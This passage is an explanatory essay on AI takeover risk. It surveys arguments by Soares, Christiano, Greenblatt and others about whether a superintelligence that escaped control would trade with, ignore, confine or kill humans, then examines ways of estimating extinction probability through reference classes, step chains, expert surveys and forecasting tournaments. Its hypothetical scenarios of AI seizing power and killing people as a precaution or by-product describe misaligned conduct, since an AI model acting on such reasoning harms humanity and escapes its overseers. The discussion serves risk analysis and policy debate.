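People cannot force ants to do this work. They don't trade with ants for it either, which Grace explains by saying that people cannot tell ants what they want or what they would give in return. Even a message as simple as "go over there and we won't kill you" would help both sides. AI systems can talk to people, so humans and machines would not face this obstacle.

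But Grace concedes that humans might be less useful to machines than talking ants would be to us, because ants can do things that people cannot, while machines may eventually do everything that people can.

Critics reply that communication makes trade possible, but the weaker party also needs some way to refuse. People can give a dog instructions and reward it for following them, but a dog that earns millions in films still gets only treats. Breeders replace uncooperative animals with cooperative ones. Human slaves could negotiate, but their owners still took their work without paying for it.

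An offer to spare humans if they move elsewhere is a poor bargain for the same reason. Those who accept give up land and get only survival in return. Some people would refuse or sabotage the machines, and no human government could promise that everyone would comply.

People would have more to bargain with while machines still depended on chips and power stations that humans controlled. They could offer to help the machines in exchange for a guaranteed share of the future. But they would have to know in advance that the machines would keep the agreement once nobody could enforce it.

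### Killing as a by-product or a precaution

If people had nothing to sell, machines might ignore them. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that being ignored would be fatal. He considers a superintelligent AI that is indifferent to humans and can achieve its goals better with more resources. If it surrounded the Sun with collectors to capture all the light, the Earth would freeze.

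An AI could also burn living things for fuel. Soares recalls, without having rechecked the figure, that the biosphere holds about as much energy per square metre as ten days of sunlight. If that is right, fuel is a weak motive. In a long reply to the essay, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano says he thinks it much more likely that rapid industrial growth would ruin the climate and kill people incidentally. Orangutans are in danger for much the same reason, as human activity harms them as a side effect.

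Soares also gives a motive a superintelligence could have for killing people deliberately. Humans who had built one superintelligence could build another, and the second might rival the first. He thinks it would be easier to get rid of people than to watch them forever. Tasmanian farmers made a similar choice when they killed thylacines instead of guarding their sheep better.

But a very powerful machine could easily guard people. One commenter on Soares's essay points out that several superintelligent police for every person would take up a negligible share of its resources. A weaker machine would not have those resources to spare, and might have to kill people to win, or carry out threats to make them surrender. Christiano and Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, therefore expect a takeover by weaker machines to kill more people. Greenblatt adds, in Redwood Research's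 *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), that failed attempts could also kill many people, although machines that needed human allies for a while would have a reason to hold back.

A larger advantage over humans would make it easier for machines to take control, but it would also reduce their need to kill anyone to do so. This complicates the evolutionary argument, which suggests that people are in more danger the further machines surpass them.

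### The price of sparing people

The optimistic reply to Soares is that the solar system is enormous and people need very little of it. The share of the Sun's light that reaches the Earth is

(R / 2d)²

where R is the Earth's radius, about 6,400 km, and d is its distance from the Sun, about 150 million km. This comes to 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or less than half a billionth. Yudkowsky compares it to asking Bernard Arnault, who then had $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but he will not give $77 to a stranger merely because he is rich. He has to want to.

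Yudkowsky's estimate of the resources needed to keep humans alive is even lower. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, which is about five millionths of the sunlight that falls on the Earth. He accepts that a machine that wanted to keep people alive could do so with almost none of its resources, but he denies that this would make it want to.

Christiano agrees that sparing humans would take very little of an AI's resources, but draws the opposite conclusion. He guesses that killing everyone would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its eventual resources. A trillionth of what humanity earns is about $100 a year, and humanity spends far more than that on protecting the environment, or on honouring gods that most people don't believe in. With so little to gain, an AI that had even a very faint wish to keep people alive would not kill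 them for resources, though one that disliked them very slightly might kill them anyway.

The dispute is mainly about whether a machine that had escaped human control would care about people at all. Soares thinks that making it care a little is almost as hard as making it share human values completely. He argues in *Niceness is unnatural* that human kindness depends on many details of how our minds work, and that those details would be different in a very different mind. This argument is less convincing because developers don't pick minds at random. They train AI systems on human writing and reward them for treating people well, so some trace of kindness could survive even if the training failed in other ways, just as humans came to care about whales without anyone planning it.

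Greenblatt sides with Christiano and works out when an AI's faint wish to keep people alive would be enough to save them. He estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay the AI's industrial expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. The AI might still wreck the Earth and keep people in a shelter. He considers total extinction unlikely, though he expects a takeover to kill a large share of humanity. He also thinks that other beings, such as aliens the AI later met, might offer it something in return for sparing people. Soares finds some rescue of this kind plausible but does not think anyone should count on it.

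Even a tiny share of a vast future can be a lot to give up. A reader of the notes imagines an AI that counts each human death as a loss of 1 and each star it can use as a gain of 1,000. For this AI, killing eight billion people is as bad as losing eight million stars, so it would give up the whole solar system to avoid killing them. But if it expects to reach 10²⁰ stars, a billionth of them is a hundred billion stars, and even a trillionth is a hundred million. If sparing humans caused a delay that lost it that many stars, the AI would let everyone die to avoid the delay, although it would prefer that they lived.

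Competition between AI systems could also give each more to lose by sparing humans. Suppose two AI systems each double their factories every ten days, and one pauses for ten days to move people to safety. It ends up with half as many factories as its rival, or a third of the total instead of half. The pause hardly affects what the two could gain together, but it may decide which of them wins. Christiano thinks such a conflict is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. Soares expects one AI to pull ahead too quickly for a long struggle over resources to take place.

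An AI could also fail to act on a genuine wish. Greenblatt notes that human organizations rarely act on very small priorities unrelated to their main work, even when these would take few resources. John Clark Levin, replying to Greenblatt on *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, doubts that every dangerous AI would weigh the consequences calmly. He suggests that a discovery in physics might overturn an AI's understanding of the world and lead it to kill people even at great risk to itself.

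### Robot masters and irrelevant humans

Dyer and Gacs, two of the researchers Kruel interviewed, disagreed about what would save humans once they had lost their leading role. Dyer relied on the goodwill of our "robot masters". He imagined them taking human life to new planets, where people would thrive only because the machines wanted them there. Humans would then be in the position of dogs, or of animals in a good zoo.

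Gacs instead expected humans to survive the way house mice do, by being too irrelevant to eradicate. He admitted that species die out every day without anyone intending it, but assumed that at least some people would find ways to survive for a few more centuries.

Machines that considered humans irrelevant would have little reason to exterminate them deliberately, but their industry could still destroy the habitat humans need. Mice do well because they breed fast and can live on scraps. Humans breed slowly, but they eat almost anything, and they settled the Arctic without metal tools. Small groups could probably survive a badly damaged climate, but not an Earth without sunlight. Gacs's answer is therefore plausible if the machines' industry stays limited. If it grows until it uses everything within reach, humans would survive only if somebody wanted them alive, which is Dyer's answer.

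Humans could also be in danger if machines wanted to keep them. People kept wolves by breeding them into dogs, some with faces so flat that they struggle to breathe. Soares suspects that an AI that cared slightly about "something kinda like humans" would replace humans with an improved imitation. Greenblatt counts it as death if a machine rewires people's brains without their informed consent so that they approve of it. By that standard, a healthy, contented population would not show that the original people had survived.

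## Can a probability be put on extinction or enslavement?

People who work on AI have put the chance that it will cause human extinction at zero, at 70% and at many values in between. Any such number is hard to defend. To estimate the chance, some people count similar cases in the past, some multiply the probabilities of the steps that lead to disaster, and others ask experts or experienced forecasters. Almost all of this work is about extinction and loss of control rather than enslavement.

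### A single precedent

An insurer can estimate the chance that a house will burn down from the share of similar houses that burned last year. Those houses are the reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate how often an outcome occurs. For smarter machines, the obvious reference class is species that became technological, and humans are its only member.

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for small samples. If an outcome occurred in s of n past cases, its probability in the next case is

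(s + 1) / (n + 2)

Humans are the only technological species so far, and they gained control over the other species, so the rule gives a probability of 2/3 that the next technological species will do the same. But a smarter machine is also an invention, and no invention has yet gained control over humanity. If there have been 1,000 important inventions, the same rule gives a probability of 1 in 1,002, or about 0.1%. The estimate therefore changes more than six hundredfold depending on whether a smarter machine is counted as a technological species or as an invention.

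The single precedent also has the selection problem that Bostrom noticed in evolution's record. Anyone who asks how often highly intelligent species arise belongs to one, so we can learn very little from our own existence about how often high intelligence evolves. We may learn more about what intelligent species do to others, but that depends on what we would expect to see if the evolutionary argument were false.

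Bayes' rule shows how much depends on this. Let A be the claim that the more capable party ends up deciding for the less capable one, and let E be the observation that humans decide for other large animals. Then

P(A | E) = P(A) × P(E | A) / [P(A) × P(E | A) + P(not A) × P(E | not A)]

Suppose someone gives A a probability of 10% before considering the human case. Suppose also that a species able to ask the question would find itself in charge 90% of the time if A is true and 30% of the time if A is false. The human case is then three times as likely if A is true, so the probability of A rises to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.27), or 25%. But if every species able to ask the question would find itself in charge whether or not A is true, the probability stays at 10%.

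The second case seems too strict. Asking the question takes language and leisure, and people had both for thousands of years while wild mammals still far outweighed them and their animals. A clever species that lived as one among many could also have asked it. So the human precedent is probably some evidence for A, but the likelihood ratio of three and the starting probability are both guesses. A ratio of three raises a starting probability of 1% to about 3%, and one of 50% to 75%.

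None of these figures is a probability of extinction, because somebody would still have to build the machines, and the machines would have to kill people or let them die.

### Multiplying the steps

Instead of relying on one precedent, a forecaster can break the path to disaster into steps, estimate the probability of each and multiply the results. Abram Demski, then a doctoral student in computer science at the University of Southern California, did this when Alexander Kruel interviewed him about AI risk. He considered a self-modifying machine of roughly human ability that nobody had proved safe, and thought it would very probably cause extinction if it met five conditions.

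| Condition | Demski's probability |
|---|---|
| It has long-term goals of its own | 0.1 |
| Nobody has socialized it | 0.1 |
| It works out how to use spare computing power on the internet | 0.9 |
| Its goal is very bad for humans | 0.5 |
| It has no peers of similar ability | 0.1 |

The product is 0.00045. Demski raised this to 0.001 because he had described only one narrow path and others might exist. His first version included an extra factor of 0.1 by mistake, and he had settled on 0.0001 until a reader pointed out the error. Both totals had looked reasonable to him, although one was ten times the other.

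The last condition is an example of how easily a chain of conditions can leave out a path to extinction. Demski noted that if the machine did have peers, extinction would require most of them to have bad goals. If that is 10% likely, this second path has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or about 0.0008, nearly twice that of the path he calculated.

Demski distrusted the procedure himself. He had listed factors that might reduce the risk and multiplied them, so each new factor made the result smaller. He wondered whether he had found so many because he had been looking for them. He also noticed that his answer was well below his earlier estimates, even though he had tried harder to refute the danger when making them.

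Yudkowsky calls this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is the forecaster Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination. A 50% chance of clearing each hurdle gives a 0.5⁶ chance of clearing all six, or just under 2%. Trump won the nomination, though that alone doesn't prove the forecast wrong. But a candidate who has cleared three hurdles is probably stronger than he first seemed, so his chance of clearing the fourth should be higher than the original estimate.

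Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* handles this better because it estimates the probability of each step assuming all the earlier ones have happened. The estimates cover the period up to 2070.

| Step | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
| People can afford to build highly capable AI that plans and understands power | 65% |
| They have good reason to build and use it | 80% |
| Versions that do not seek power are much harder to build than tempting versions that do | 40% |
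| Some systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| They end up taking power from nearly everyone for good | 40% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. If each of the first five figures were ten percentage points higher, it would be 12%, and if each were ten points lower, it would be just under 2%. Few people can tell whether they are 40% or 50% confident in something, so the method cannot distinguish between these totals. In 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

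A forecaster can also build the chain from the conditions for a good outcome. Soares has argued that many different failures could lead to disaster, so a good outcome requires many things to go right. If it requires five, each 80% likely, the chance of a good outcome is 0.8⁵, or 33%, and the chance of disaster is 67%. A forecaster can therefore get a low or a high probability of disaster by choosing whether to list the conditions for disaster or the conditions for avoiding it.

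The steps are still useful for locating a disagreement. Someone who accepts all of Carlsmith's figures except the fifth, and puts that at 4% instead of 40%, gets a total of 0.5%. The two can then focus on whether people could stop the machines, rather than on the cost of building them. The total is still not a probability of extinction, because Carlsmith's catastrophe is a permanent loss of power, which people might survive.

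### What experts answer

Kruel's other interviewees mostly gave a figure or a phrase without explaining how they reached it. AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* (2014) counts 37 experts and concludes that most found extinction by human-level AI implausible. Pat Hayes answered "Zero" and called the idea ludicrous. Tim Finin said 0.001, and Brandon Rohrer said less than 1%. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, said it might be 5% or 50% and that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

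Pei Wang, who works on general-purpose AI, refused to give a number. He thought it made little sense to talk of "probability" here unless the word lost all its mathematical meaning. Probability has a clear meaning for dice and house fires, where we can count cases. For an event that can happen only once, a probability describes how confident someone is, and Wang objects that people read it as a measurement.

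Kruel did not claim to have a representative sample. He wrote to well-known researchers, people he found through searches and people his readers recommended. His question was also conditional on somebody having built self-modifying AI, so the answers cannot be compared with estimates that include the chance that nobody builds it.

AI Impacts has put similar questions to much larger groups of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first round, from 2016, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round. Researchers answered the latest round in December 2024, and AI Impacts published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business press,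 gives the main figures from that round.

| Round | Researchers | Outcome | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | An "extremely bad" long-run effect of human-level AI, such as extinction | 5% | not given |
| 2023 | 2,778 | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| 2024 | 1,580 | The same as in 2023 | 10% | 18.3% |

Not every researcher in a round answered this question. The means are higher than the medians because a minority gave very high figures. If nine people say 5% and one says 95%, the median is 5% but the mean is 14%.

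The median doubled between 2023 and 2024, but the mean rose by only about two points. Most people answer in round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once slightly more than half of them choose at least 10%. Grace and colleagues found that between 37.8% and 51.4% did so in 2023, depending on the wording. In 2024, the figure was 51% for three wordings combined. Researchers probably did become more worried, but by less than the doubled median suggests.

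Only about 10% of the researchers whom AI Impacts invited in 2024 replied. Nobody knows what the other 90% would have answered, but if their average were 1%, the mean for everyone invited would be 0.1 × 18.3% + 0.9 × 1%, or 2.7%. In 2023 most of the groups that AI Impacts could compare replied at similar rates, which is somewhat reassuring, but people who find the subject silly may be less likely to reply in every group. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented too, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds names.

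Expertise in building AI may also be of limited help in forecasting its effects. In 2022, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2059. A year later the date was 2047, and by the end of 2024 it was 2042, a shift of 17 years in little more than two. Researchers' estimates of extinction depend partly on when such machines arrive.

### Experts who agree because they read the same things

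Between 2023 and 2024, AI Impacts also interviewed people who work on AI risk. *Interview on the strength of the evidence for AI risk claims* reports that one of them, an associate professor on the alignment team of a major AI laboratory, gave a 25% chance of extinction caused by AI by 2100 and an 85% chance of permanent human disempowerment by then.

The two figures add up to more than 100%, so the outcomes must overlap. If extinction counts as disempowerment, this researcher gives a 60% chance that people survive without control and only a 15% chance that they keep it. A survey that asks about "extinction or disempowerment" would record only the combined 85% and omit the most interesting part of this view, which is the split between extinction and survival without control.

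The researcher agreed with critics that the evidence is weaker and more speculative than people usually require for expensive policies, but gave three reasons for believing it anyway: a good record of judging other uncertain questions, the accomplished people who share the belief, and the poor quality of the counterarguments. Only the third reason concerns AI. Everyone AI Impacts interviewed was already worried about AI risk and worked on reducing it, and *Interviews on the strength of the evidence for AI risk claims* warns that this gives them an incentive to see the evidence as strong.

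It is also risky to count other people's confidence as evidence, because they may be counting yours. Suppose n people make estimates and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. Their average is then only as reliable as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent people. With 1,489 researchers, the number whose answers AI Impacts combined in 2024, and a correlation of just 0.1, this is about ten. The correlation is invented, but the researchers do attend the same conferences and read the same arguments.

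*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question, five times each. The median answer was 10%, and the models differed far less than human experts do. They learned from much the same writing, including reports of the expert surveys, so their answers are not independent. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the 241 models provide about as much information as two independent opinions.

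### How wording changes the answer

Published estimates differ partly because people are answering different questions. In September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, several well-known researchers gave their own estimates. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, and *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects some higher estimates.

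| Who | Probability of extinction | By when | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | more than 10% | within a decade | none stated |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | about 50% | no date | none stated |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% | within three years | no regulation or coordinated slowdown |
| The professor AI Impacts interviewed | 25% | 2100 | none stated |

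If the risk were the same every year, the professor's 25% would be about 0.4% a year, Hubinger's 10% about 1% and Williams's 70% about 33%. Irving's 50% has no annual equivalent because it has no date, so it could apply to this century or to the next million years.

The condition on Williams's 70% estimate, that there is no regulation or slowdown, matters as much as the date. If there is an even chance of regulation or a slowdown, and either would reduce the risk to 10%, his overall probability is 40%. A newspaper that prints the 70% without the condition makes him sound much more certain of disaster than he is.

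Journalists and campaigners also sought these people out. Palisade Research, a non-profit, published interviews with Irving and eleven other current or former employees of AI companies. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade admits the sample is not representative, because it approached its own contacts and mainly those with something to say agreed. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, one of the twelve, put the probability of extinction at 10% or more and called that an absurdly high number.

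Small changes in wording can affect the results of even careful surveys. In 2023, AI Impacts asked some researchers for the probability that "future AI advances" would cause human extinction or severe disempowerment, and others for the probability that human inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome. The second event cannot be more probable than the first, which also includes extinction through deliberate misuse of AI. But the median estimate was 10% for the second and 5% for the first, probably because naming a cause makes a disaster easier to imagine.

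The same survey series has an even larger gap on dates. In the 2024 round, researchers put a 50% chance on machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but a 50% chance on the automation of every occupation only by 2098. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the known weaknesses of expert surveys. An occupation is more or less a set of tasks, so the 56-year gap is hard to explain by a difference in meaning. If people's dates depend this much on the wording of the question, their sense of a 5% risk is hard to trust.

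Answers also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at an event at Harvard University, using a question adapted from the 2023 round. Before the event, the audience's mean answer was 50.5%, about three times that of the AI researchers. People who go to an event about existential risk are probably already more worried than others. The organizers had also added a note about "unimpeded" development, offered ranges instead of a blank space, and asked more than two years later, when AI was much more capable. We can't tell how much of the gap each of these factors explains.

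The form of the answer has perhaps the largest effect. The Forecasting Research Institute asked American college graduates for the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100. People who answered in percentages gave a median of 2%. Others, who saw examples of very unlikely events and could write their answer as "1 in" some number, gave a median of 1 in 30 million, so the first figure is 600,000 times the second. On a percentage scale, 1% feels like almost nothing, and few people think of writing 0.000003%.

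### Forecasting tournaments

One remedy is to ask superforecasters, people who have predicted political and economic events unusually well in earlier contests. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought 89 of them together with 80 experts, some of them on AI, in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The participants worked in teams for several months, explained their forecasts and could win money for persuading others. These were the final median forecasts for 2100.

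| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2.1% | 12% |
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |

The tournament counted an outcome as extinction if fewer than 5,000 people survived. The AI experts gave extinction a probability about eight times as high as the superforecasters did, and months of argument hardly narrowed the gap.

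Some of the tournament's shorter-term questions now have answers. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Both groups had badly underestimated progress, the superforecasters more so. But across all the questions settled by then, the institute found the two groups about equally accurate, so we can't use their records to decide whose estimate of extinction is more reliable.

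Waiting until 2100 will not settle the question either. Human survival to that date is 99.6% likely on the superforecasters' figure and 97% likely on the experts', so by Bayes' rule it would favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.03. If humans are extinct by then, nobody will be left to check the forecasts or learn from the mistakes in them.

The institute later tried to find out why people disagree. In a project it published in 2024, 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent about eight weeks reading and arguing. At the end, the median worried participant still put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at about 20%, and the median sceptic at about 0.1%. For some very bad outcome from AI within a thousand years, the medians were about 40% and 30%. Most of the sceptics therefore did not think AI was safe, but they expected large changes to take much longer. Asking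 about 2100 had hidden how much the two groups agreed.

The institute now surveys a standing panel of experts. In 2025, a quarter of them put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 at 81% or more, while another quarter put it at 30% or less. The problems are a published list of famous mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize, so hardly anyone could misunderstand the question. Since experts disagree this much about whether AI will solve one of them, it isn't surprising that they also disagree about extinction.

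In late spring 2026 the institute also asked for the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least 10% of the world's population. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek account of a Bloomberg article, presents this project as the best attempt so far. The Greek account says nobody knows whether AI will kill everyone, and its second-best answer is "probably not", though with worryingly high odds. A catastrophe that killed 10% of people would leave more than seven billion alive, so even a reliable answer to the institute's question would not give the probability of extinction.

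### Should policy rely on the numbers?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think governments should ignore estimates of the probability of extinction by AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability with past cases, a tested theory or a good record of personal judgement. Astronomers have both past cases and a theory for asteroid impacts. In their view, forecasters have no comparable past cases or theory for extinction by AI, so they can rely only on judgement, and nobody has shown skill at judging such rare events.

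Simple arithmetic supports them on skill. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 100 separate disasters, and none happens. If 1% was right every time, this result had a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, so it would be little evidence against her forecasts even if the true chance was 0.01%. She would need about 300 such forecasts before the probability of seeing no disasters fell to 5%. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on questions with much less extreme odds.

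In September 2026, Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade did not seem unreasonable, but also that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. These remarks can both be true if the 10% only means that he is seriously worried and far from certain, but a listener could easily take it for the result of a calculation.

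But a government makes a judgement about the risk even if no official puts a number on it, because doing nothing means acting as if the risk were small. Words can also hide disagreement. In 1951 the American intelligence analyst Sherman Kent asked colleagues what odds they had meant when they jointly wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was "a serious possibility". Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

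A policy also may not need an exact figure. Suppose a precaution costs c and removes a fraction f of a risk that would cause a loss of L. It is worth its cost if the probability p of the disaster satisfies

p > c / (f × L)

If each of eight billion lives is worth $1 million, L is $8,000 trillion. A programme of safety research that costs $10 billion and removes a tenth of the risk is then worthwhile if p is more than about 1 in 80,000. The superforecasters, the AI experts and Hubinger would all approve it. A halt to AI development that costs $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's output, and removes half the risk is worthwhile only if p is more than 2.5%. The experts' 3% would justify the halt and the superforecasters' 0.38% would not. (The costs and benefits are invented.)

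The dispute about exact probabilities therefore hardly matters for precautions that require little sacrifice, but it is decisive for those that require a great deal. Narayanan and Kapoor take a similar view, favouring policies that would help even if the risk turned out to be negligible. They object to burdensome restrictions that make sense only if the risk is high.

The formula can also justify spending billions on all sorts of imaginary dangers, because when the loss is so large, somebody only has to claim a probability of 1 in 80,000. The professor AI Impacts interviewed had heard this objection from clever critics, who said that if they accepted such arguments about AI, they would also have to believe many other people with wild claims. The professor agreed that this kind of evidence is easier to fake. So the formula is useful only for dangers that have passed some earlier test, such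 as having a mechanism that experts have tried and failed to rule out.

A range represents such weak evidence better than a single figure. Legg's answer of 5% or 50% is more informative than the midpoint, 27.5%, because it shows how little he thinks anyone knows. But ranges become very wide when a forecaster combines them. If the probability of losing control is between 5% and 50%, and the probability of extinction after loss of control is also between 5% and 50%, then the probability of extinction by that route is between 0.25% and 25%. A range this wide rules out both complacency and certain doom, but it would not settle whether to halt AI development in the example above.

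The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which Yoshua Bengio chairs, describes experts as divided on loss of control and does not try to settle the disagreement. Some experts find loss of control implausible, while others think it likely enough to deserve attention because the harm would be so severe. This description fits the surveys better than any single probability does.

There are no estimates for enslavement. Kruel, AI Impacts and the tournament's organizers asked about extinction, disempowerment or mass death, but not about forced labour. To get a figure, one would have to multiply the chance that machines take control, the chance that they still need human work if they do, and the chance that force is then cheaper for them than wages. If each of these lies between 5% and 50%, the product lies between about 0.01% and 12.5%, a thousandfold range.
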